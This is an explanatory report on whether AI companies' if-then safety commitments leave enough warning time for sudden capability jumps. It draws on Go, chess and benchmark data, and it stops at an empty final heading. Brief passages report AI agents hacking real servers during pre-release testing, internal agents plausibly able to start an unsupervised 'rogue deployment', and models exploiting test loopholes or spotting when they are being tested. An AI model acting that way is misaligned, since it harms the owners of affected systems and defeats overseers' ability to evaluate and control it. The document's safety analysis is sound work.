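# Do If-Then Safety Commitments Leave Enough Warning Time for Abrupt Jumps in AI Capability?

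## How is an if-then commitment supposed to give warning?

An if-then commitment is an AI company's promise that if a model has a specified dangerous capability, specified protections will be in place, even if that requires a delay. Companies make these promises mainly about their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and publish them in documents called safety frameworks. The first two were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks for their own rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

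METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* gave an early general account of the idea in September 2023, shortly after Anthropic announced its own policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "if-then commitment" and called for companies to make such commitments until regulation was complete. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, then explained it at length in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank on international affairs.

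Part of the appeal of if-then commitments was political. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support a commitment because they think it will soon force companies to build protections. People who expect those capabilities late or never can support it because they think it will require little more than some testing. Both groups can agree because companies don't have to build the expensive protections until there is evidence of dangerous capabilities. But that evidence has to arrive early enough for somebody to act on it.

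### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example starts from a capability threshold (he calls it a tripwire), the level of a dangerous capability at which a company needs stronger protections. A model reaches this threshold if it could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with a substantial chance of success. In his notes, he describes the novice as someone who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent.

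The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing. A company that cannot provide both protections should not "deploy or even store" the model until it can.

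To apply the rule, the company has to find out how close its models are to the threshold. Nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many produce a weapon. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most dangerous-capability tests, such as sets of questions on biology and chemistry, are far easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is very probably a long way from the threshold, but one that does well may be near it, past it, or still well short of it.

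Companies therefore set an alarm level below the threshold, and they often call the margin between the two a safety buffer. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers with less advanced models, includes such alarm levels. Its "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" are deliberately low scores on simple benchmarks, and stricter measures take effect when a model exceeds them. One good reason for a wide margin is that, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2023, tests can demonstrate a capability but cannot reliably rule it out. A model that lacked the capability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting or after further training. But METR worried about tests that "constantly sound false alarms". A company that has responded to several false alarms will respond more slowly to the next alarm.

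After the alarm, the company has to decide whether to believe it, since the model may, for example, only have memorised similar problems from its training data. If the company believes the alarm, engineers and security staff build whatever protections are missing. If a model is going to reach the threshold before they finish, the company pauses development. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky expected this pause to begin even earlier, at the first signs that the threshold was near.

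### The timing condition

Five quantities decide whether all this finishes in time.

- The margin, M, is the distance in capability from the alarm level to the threshold.
- The growth rate, g, is how much capability the company's best model gains per month.
- The test interval, T, is the longest time the company allows between tests.
- The decision delay, d, is the time from a test result to a decision to act on it.
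- The response time, R, is the time the company then needs to get the required protections working.

In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody finds out until the next test, T later. The decision takes d and the protections take R. Capability keeps growing in the meantime, and it covers the margin in M/g months. So the protections are ready only if

M/g ≥ T + d + R.

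The warning time in this case is M/g − T, and the company spends d of that deciding. Suppose the margin is two doublings of capability, the company tests every six months, and it takes one month to decide.

| | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross the margin (M/g) | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| Wait for the next test (T) | 6 months | 6 months |
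| Decision (d) | 1 month | 1 month |
| Left for building protections | 7 months | 0.2 months |

Growth is almost twice as fast in the right-hand column, but the usable warning falls from seven months to about six days. Testing and deciding take seven months however fast the models improve, so faster growth shortens only the time left to build safeguards. If a test happens to fall just as the model reaches the alarm level, the company has 13 months at the slower rate or 6.2 months at the faster one, but a commitment has to work without that lucky timing.

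R is rarely small. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserved if-then commitments for dangers whose remedies are costly or take a long time to prepare. A company can apply a quick, cheap remedy as soon as the danger looks plausible. His examples of remedies that suit if-then commitments are refusals that users cannot talk their way around, security strong enough to prevent theft of the model weights, and assurance that models will not seek power on their own account. He saw no guarantee that the first would be achieved on any particular schedule.

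A company can shorten the wait by starting work before the alarm. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has a space for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of when models will reach the next level of risk. Work that begins in response to a forecast doesn't have to fit between the alarm and the threshold, but it does have to compete for staff and money with work that is needed now.

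Few publications compare warning time with the time needed to respond. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does so for a hypothetical AI assistant already in public use. In its simulation, someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the model's refusals across the board, and the risk passes the acceptable level three months later. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which leaves two months to spare, though the one-month figure is arbitrary, according to a footnote. If better safeguards aren't ready in time, the developer can easily restrict access to the product, but there is no similarly easy alternative when weight security has to be built from scratch.

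The condition optimistically assumes that a test will catch any model above the alarm level. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, dropped that assumption. They put danger on a single scale and gave the tests a sensitivity k, the rate at which testers detect danger per unit of the scale. If k is constant, testers have an e^(−kx) chance of still not having noticed a crossing when the model is a distance x beyond it. In their illustration, cutting the sensitivity to a quarter raised the average detection lag from 0.5 to 1.5 time steps and left nearly a one-in-ten chance of never noticing. When the tests also became sparse shortly above the danger level, that chance rose to four in ten.

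Their formula also applies to an alarm level. A model that reaches the threshold has crossed the whole margin M, so the chance that no alarm has sounded is e^(−kM). For a margin of two units, this is about 2 percent if k is 2 and 37 percent if k is 0.5. A wider margin therefore gives both more time and more chances of detection. However, sensitivity may be getting worse. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

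More frequent testing helps as long as capability climbs steadily. In the fast column of the table, monthly tests would leave 5.2 months for building instead of 0.2. They would leave no time after a jump, which is a gain from one tested model to the next that is at least as large as the margin. A jump can take capability from below the alarm level to above the threshold in one step. When that happens, even daily tests would give no warning, because there is no model in between to test.

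Developers can make the steps smaller by testing unfinished versions of a model. METR suggests light tests during training at each doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. This will catch a capability that builds up gradually over a training run. It is less useful when a capability comes from a new training method, or from a tool that someone connects to a finished model. Waiting for signs of faster progress before testing more often is weaker still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks Google's framework down for relying on this, on the grounds that jumps "may be larger than mitigations can prepare for" by the time anyone notices them.

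### Warning and waiting

So far the company has been trying to have its protections ready before it needs them, which would avoid any delay. It can also protect people by refusing to use a new model until it has tested the model and put the protections in place. Waiting requires no warning, so it works even after a jump, but it delays the model's use.

If the response time is six months and capability doubles every 7 months, the company in the table finishes its protections with a month to spare. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the protections come 5.8 months late, and a company that waits for them holds the model back that long. After a jump, it holds the model back for seven months, one to decide and six to build the protections.

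Early, easy tests are good for warning, but deciding whether to release a finished model or wait requires knowing what that model can do. For this decision, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that a company could in principle run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. He recommended these tests partly as a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly. If a model passes, no practical test remains that could show it to be harmless, and he thought the company should then act as though the model had probably crossed the threshold.

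A rule against early release doesn't prevent harm that happens before release, though. The clearest example is theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training has produced them. For a model that could help with biological weapons, METR therefore wanted the company to have strong security before building it, and effective restrictions before anyone used it, including the company's own staff. A company that discovers the capability after building the model can only protect the weights as well as it is able and build no more such models until its security improves. METR's 2025 draft also sorts protections by whether they are due before development, before internal use or before outside release. To meet those due before development, the company must know what a model will be able to do before the model exists, so it depends on warning or a forecast.

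Requiring tests before release does not protect against harm done by the tests themselves. In 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that some of their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which in this report's terms is a long decision delay.

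Companies may also start using a model internally well before they release it to the public. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Withholding a model from customers does not protect against this danger while the company's own engineers are using it.

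Finally, the company may not wait. METR's original proposal had an escape clause for a developer whose rivals were pressing ahead. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its protections were late, but in February 2026 it gave up any implied promise to do so alone. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic and a leading advocate of the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy. If he is right, people will use the model without the protections for the 5.8 months in the example.

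## How long did specialised AI systems take to go from amateur to superhuman?

How much warning an alarm gives depends on how fast capability grows after it sounds. The longest records come from specialised systems, which each do one task, such as playing chess. People ranked one another at chess and Go long before computers played either game, so researchers can roughly date when machines passed a human beginner and when they passed the best human. The human range is the span between those two levels, and the crossing time is how long machines take to get through it.

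AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long AI systems took to go from amateur to superhuman at six tasks. The estimates range from 3 years to about 49.

### Chess, Go and other tasks

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player will win. A beginner has about 800 points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at that level to 1957. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, had 2851. The climb from beginner to superhuman took 49 years, at an average of 43 points a year. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. The starting date is less certain than the end date because it comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who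 gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph has a machine above 1000 points around 1950. AI Impacts used the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to progress from beginner level to the top of the human range. The first Go program dates from 1968. By 1987 programs seem to have been better than beginners, but this is based on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs did not play in tournaments and had no ratings. According to some histories, beginners could still beat the programs of the 1990s. If so, the progress took less than twenty years. The end date, 2017, is much more certain.

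AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television, or 1961 at the latest. It dates the end to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and took the title after Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer. AI Impacts found discrepancies in the accounts of these events and calls its data "somewhat unreliable".

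StarCraft is a video game in which players build bases and armies in real time. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) reports an impression, from private discussions with programmers, that a program could beat someone who had recently learned the game as early as 1998. The end date comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, 5–0 in December 2018. MaNa placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the win showed professional but not superhuman ability. Ten months later AlphaStar could beat 99.8 percent of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019), so some people were still better than it.

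AI crossed the human range fastest in image classification, where it took about three years. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs, and a contestant gets five guesses at the label of each. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that the median of five untrained people got 19 percent wrong. The best annotator in an earlier study, who had practised and learned many of the categories, got 5.1 percent wrong. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained people in 2012 with 15.3 percent, and a Microsoft network passed the annotator in 2015 with 4.5 percent. But hardly anybody practises ImageNet, so nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated person could do. If such a person could do much better than the annotator, AI took longer to cross the human range than these dates suggest.

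The sixth task is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, starts with a 1996 algorithm that detected 88.4 percent of cases and correctly cleared 83.5 percent of images without the disease. Ophthalmologists averaged 82 and 95 percent on the same measures, so the algorithm was already close to them. In late 2016 a Google algorithm did about as well as eight ophthalmologists. Johnson puts the crossing time at about ten years, but those dates are twenty years apart and cover only the last part of the human range.

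*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that borrowed AI Impacts' template, covers limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The program Loki was better than the average player in 1997, and Cepheus was unbeatable in January 2015. The final step was quicker in no-limit hold'em, where bets can be any size. Claudico finished slightly behind professionals in 2015, its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

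| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, 1956 to 1961 | Level with the champion, 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beats a recent learner, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | about 20 |
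| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Level with experts, 2016 | 20 |
| Limit hold'em poker | Better than average, 1997 | Unbeatable, 2015 | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained human, 2012 | One trained human, 2015 | 3 |

Only the chess and Go rows run from beginner to clearly above the best human, so the rows do not all measure the same thing. Even for a single task, the answer depends on the endpoints chosen. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the annotator's 5.1 percent error rate on ImageNet as average human performance and half that rate as superhuman, so it dates the crossing from 2013 to 2017.

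### Go from 2011 to 2017

Go programs played at a strong amateur level for several years before AlphaGo. Amateurs progress through kyu grades and then dan grades, while professionals have a separate, higher dan scale. In 2011 a program called Zen reached 5 dan on a popular Go server, a level few hobbyists reach. Another program, Crazy Stone, reached 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. These programs still needed a handicap of extra stones on the board against professionals. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the highest grade, with a five-stone handicap in 2012 and then again with four stones.

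In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, in all five games of a match. No program had beaten a professional without a handicap before, and many people had thought it at least a decade away. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the method, which used one kind of neural network to choose moves and another to evaluate positions. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts still thought Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, might beat the program in March 2016. He lost 4–1. In January 2017 a newer version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, and in May it beat the world's number one, Ke Jie, 3–0.

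DeepMind's ratings show how large these steps were. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts Crazy Stone at about 1,900 Elo points. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, gives 3,144 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and 3,739 for the one that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo gained those 595 points in five months. With a lead that large, the stronger player should win about 97 percent of games. At computer chess's average rate of improvement, the same gain would have taken about fourteen years. However, the AlphaGo ratings come from games between programs and may not carry over exactly to human opponents.

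Other programs did not make the same leap. In March 2016, the month Lee Sedol lost, Zen needed three extra stones to beat a leading professional. A few months later, with two extra stones, it lost to a professional ranked 566th in the world, according to a post in the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*. Anyone judging computer Go by Zen would have expected the best humans to keep winning for some years.

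An alarm set at 5 dan would have given more than four years' warning of a program that could beat the world's best Go players. An alarm set at the first win against a professional would have given five months, and a developer that tested every six months could have missed the whole interval. DeepMind kept that win, against Fan Hui, secret until 27 January 2016, so people outside the company had only six weeks before the first game against Lee Sedol.

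Something similar happened in StarCraft. On 3 November 2018, Oriol Vinyals, who led DeepMind's AlphaStar project, said it was still a bit early for a match against the program. AlphaStar beat a professional player on 12 December and a higher-ranked one, MaNa, a week later. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019, according to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019).

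### Inside a training run

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, began with random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these suggestions to look ahead and usually finds better moves than the network first suggested. The program plays the moves selected by the search. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Because the process uses no human games, nothing in it makes progress slow down at human level.

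After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of strategy. At 36 hours it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. Its successor, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed a champion chess program in 4 hours, a champion shogi program in less than 2, and the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo in 8.

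These times each cover a single training run and depend on the amount of hardware. AlphaZero generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. A single chip would have needed more than four and a half years to generate the games that those chips produced in eight hours. Every system that learns from scratch also starts out worse than a beginner, even if earlier systems surpassed beginners decades ago. While the field as a whole went from amateur to superhuman, people could study weaker systems to prepare for stronger ones, and a training run of a few hours does not shorten that period.

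The time a system takes to improve within a training run matters more when the finished system will be far stronger than any before it, because only tests of unfinished versions can then give early warning. AlphaGo Zero would have suited such tests, since it improved smoothly and DeepMind rated successive versions. But it took only 33 hours to go from beginner's play to beating the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. No developer could build new protections in that time, so an alarm would have been useful mainly as a signal to stop the run.

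AlphaGo Zero also shows how much testing only part of a system can underestimate the whole. The final network, playing its first choice of move without any search, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search and five seconds per move, the program was rated 5,185. A tester with only the network would have ranked it among the weaker professionals, although the complete program was far stronger than any human.

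The record for Go therefore contains several quite different crossing times.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a beginner, by 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | over 30 years |
| 5-dan amateur, 2011 | Beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4 to 5 years |
| Beats a 2-dan professional, October 2015 | Wins 60 of 60 games against top professionals, January 2017 | 15 months |
| Beats a 2-dan professional, October 2015 | Beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months |
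| Beginner-like play, hour 3 of one training run | Passes the version that beat Lee Sedol, hour 36 | 33 hours |

### The dispute over "The Problem"

People who disagree about the speed of AI progress tend to cite different rows of that table. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, relied on the rows with short times in *The Problem*, an essay it posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. *The Problem* cites Go and AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI will not stay at human level for long. It holds that AI far outstrips every human at a task X "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)". In Go, AI took a year to go from never having won a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

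The statement about Go is fair. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only five months after its first match win against a professional, and fifteen months after that first win it was no longer losing even single games.

The general claim is much harder to defend, and most of the objections on LessWrong were to it. One critic thought it was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. The critic thought it was mostly true for Go only if playing Go "at all" meant beating one of the thousand best professionals, and considered that definition cherry-picked.

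A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. By a reasonable definition, Go programs had been able to play since about 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero, and chess had taken around forty years. But the defender argued that the change is sudden for anyone who needs work of a particular standard. If a job allows at most 10 percent errors, AlexNet could not do it in 2012, but by 2014 or 2015 a network could, and it was immediately faster and cheaper than a person. Similarly, Go programs had suddenly gone from useless to unbeatable as training partners.

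Another reader said this was wrong too. People had trained against Zen when it was a 5-dan amateur, and by 2014 it was probably useful to players preparing to qualify as professionals. After the Fan Hui match, Lee Sedol still said he could beat AlphaGo, and this reader thought he was probably right at the time.

The defender then suggested a milder wording, that humans can usually compete for no more than a handful of years once AI is at all competitive with professionals. The critic thought this changed the argument, because a few years of roughly human-level AI would make the danger obvious to many more people. Researchers could also examine the systems for signs of dangerous goals and use them to do safety research. The critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Others doubted that it would help so much. One compared it to raising a dragon in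 a city, where experience with the baby dragon is of little use on the first day that the grown one can defeat the army.

The company in the earlier example needs up to 13 months to test, decide and build its protections, so a handful of years would be plenty but five months would not be enough. Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice, a model that can coach a novice through the whole project, is probably closer to a professional's skill than a hobbyist's. The upper part of the human range therefore matters most, and that is where Go programs improved fastest. Chess programs were slower there. One common guide puts professional chess players at about 2200 points, and at the average speed of computer chess, getting from there to Kasparov's 2851 would take 15 years. The record supports MIRI's description of the last stage of progress in Go, but not a general rule that AI passes human experts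 almost at once.

People were already debating what AlphaGo means for AI in general before the essay appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, considered the program's success a big deal. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[Link] AlphaGo* replied that his reasoning "proves too much", because it could equally have applied when earlier Go programs reached the amateur dan grades, and those programs still could not beat professionals.

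### Games as a guide to dangerous capabilities

The seven tasks are a small, non-random sample, and AI Impacts labels its index of the studies, *Range of human performance*, a "stub". Five of the seven are games, which are popular with researchers because they have clear rules, good human players and definite results. Chess and Go also became famous challenges because computers were bad at them for so long, which biases the sample towards long crossing times. Computers overtook people at arithmetic so easily that few people think of it as a contest. Grace (2015) argued in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, published that January, before AlphaGo's first match, that AI usually crosses the human range slowly, using chess, Go, backgammon and poker as evidence. She acknowledged that arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks were exceptions, and that the games might be too similar to count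 as separate evidence.

Grace also gave a reason why more general systems might improve faster. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 Elo points. Going from beginner to Kasparov, a gap of about 2,050 points, would therefore take at least 34 doublings at the chess programs' rate, but about 7 at the rate she estimated for brains. If hardware doubles every 18 months and nothing else improves, that is at least 51 years compared with about 10. Her estimate for brains is speculative, but it suggests that chess programs may have taken a long time partly because they gained so little from better hardware.

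These systems also had very different resources behind them. Zen reached 5 dan on one 26-core machine, while the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 176 graphics processors and was built by one of the world's best-funded laboratories. One participant in a LessWrong discussion attributed much of the sudden progress to this rapid increase in effort, and thought a similar jump less likely with general AI because companies will already be spending too much to multiply it as quickly. This argument is more reassuring about a model's overall ability than about a particular skill that companies have neglected, because a company that suddenly starts training its models hard on that skill could produce a jump like DeepMind's in Go.

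The width of the human range depends partly on whether it includes people who have hardly practised. The same participant guessed that a median person who trained extensively could reach a few amateur dan. If everyone trained like that, only about ten handicap stones might separate an unusually bad player from the best. Around AlphaZero's level, doubling the size of the network added about one stone of strength, so ten stones would take a network roughly a thousand times larger. The decades in the table include a long period when programs were better only than people who had hardly practised. That period can be valuable for an if-then commitment, but only if the company sets its alarm at that level of skill.

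A program can also be superhuman on average and still have weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2002 the professional Gautam Rao beat a strong poker program because it did not adapt to its opponents. In January 2019 MaNa won his rematch with AlphaStar by repeatedly provoking the same blunder. The version he beat could see only one part of the map at a time and had trained for half as long as the earlier one. Korzekwa thought those handicaps contributed more to its loss than the blunder did. Speed probably contributed a lot to AlphaStar's earlier wins. In combat it needed bursts of almost 500 precise commands a minute, and Korzekwa found no human who clearly managed more than 450.

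Such weaknesses would delay the date when a program counts as better than every human. They matter less for some dangerous capabilities. A Go player can search for moves that the program handles badly, but a novice asking a model for help with a weapon wants the model to succeed, and may get enough help despite a few strange gaps in its knowledge.

Outside games, a good test score can also greatly overstate practical ability. In 2024, nine years after the ImageNet crossing, people still recognised objects better than models did in real-world applications, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding today's AI* (2024). For diabetic retinopathy, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from American veterans. The algorithms detected between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did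 no better than human graders. The crossing times for these two tasks may therefore understate how long AI takes to become able to do the job in practice.

Finally, all these systems crossed the human range one task at a time. DeepMind used AlphaZero's method to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. Developers of game programs always knew which skill was about to improve. But with a general-purpose model, one training run can improve hundreds of skills, including some that nobody was trying to improve.

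## How fast are general-purpose models moving through the human range?

General-purpose models have hundreds of skills to rate, whereas chess and Go programs each had one. Most benchmarks (standard tests) for those skills stop being useful within months or a few years because new models score close to full marks. Two measures have lasted long enough to show a trend. One combines many benchmarks into a single score, and researchers have placed groups of people on the same scale. The other is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

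### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark can't separate two models if it is far too easy or far too hard for both. But if some models have been tested on an easy benchmark and a moderate one, and others on the same moderate benchmark and a hard one, the overlapping results link all three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI updates as new models appear, uses the same method.

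Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit better should score 73 percent, and a model two units better should score 88 percent. Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predictions as close as possible to 1,324 real scores. Only differences in capability matter, so they set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

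On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their scores rise in a nearly straight line over time, even though the formula contains no dates.

A single line does not show that progress has sped up, however. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside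 tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may not have accelerated because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

One company's rate of improvement can also double while the trend in the industry's best score looks steady. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The industry's best score sped up only once, because the lead passed from one company to the other. This matters because an if-then commitment depends on how fast the company's own models improve.

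### Where people fall on the scale

A capability score of 2.65 means little by itself. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* therefore added groups of people to the data as if each group were a model, using human scores from earlier studies of the same benchmarks. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of the top three models over time to estimate when AI passed each group.

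| Human group | Who is in it | Capability | When models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists with a PhD or similar expertise | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts' combined answers or team scores | 2.97 | No date given; GPT-5 had 2.81 |
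| Top performer | Elite mathematicians, best players and similar | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Models took 14 months to go from the average human to the skilled generalist and another 15 to reach the domain expert. The forecast for the step from expert to top performer is 29 months because that gap is twice as wide. The forecast's 95 percent interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028, but it excludes uncertainty about where the top performers belong on the scale.

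That uncertainty is large because most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers have two, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and one from a leading player of a game about recognising places in pictures. The experts' position is also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, specialists scored 69.7 percent in one study and 81.2 percent in another.

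The researchers also had to leave out eight of the 38 benchmarks, such as puzzles that nearly everyone can solve but were difficult for AI. With those eight included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Ordinary people had mostly taken common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, and the scale gives more credit for tasks that are harder for AI.

Leading models did better than the experts who took the same tests of closed-ended technical questions. The researchers' claim that models have passed the average human, the skilled generalist and the domain expert covers only accuracy on such questions, as they told a reader who objected that all three are still employable and so, in some sense, cannot have been passed. This is a narrower achievement than AlphaGo's, because a Go rating covers the whole activity of playing Go, whereas answering science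 questions is a small part of a scientist's job.

### Four scales instead of one

In August 2026 the same researchers replaced the single score with four, one for each skill. Each benchmark draws on the four skills in different proportions, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. This version was much better at predicting scores the researchers had held back. They chose names for the skills after looking at which benchmarks depended most on each.

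| Skill | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science and mathematics questions | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with the skilled generalist | Above a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above the average human, below experts | Expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
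| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy tests | Unknown, because nobody has tested them | None |

The first row includes questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Domain experts answered 60.5 percent of its biology questions correctly, and the best model answered 87.5 percent. In chemistry, the experts scored 43.3 percent and the best model 80.9 percent. But every model on this scale since 2023 has scored above the human groups, so scores evidently depend on breadth of recall, and no specialist remembers as much from as many fields as a language model does. To meet Karnofsky's threshold of coaching a novice through making a weapon, a model must also notice and correct the novice's mistakes over a long project.

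The agentic row is closer to that, and also less certain. Only 6 percent of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to make assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. They fitted their statistical model ten times. In four of those fits, the human groups were much lower on the agentic scale and AI models were about to pass all of them, though the AI models were still below the average human at abstract puzzles.

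At the end of August 2026, the best models were above the human range in one skill and somewhere in the middle of it in another. A company that tracked only a combined index could therefore badly misjudge a particular danger.

### Time horizons

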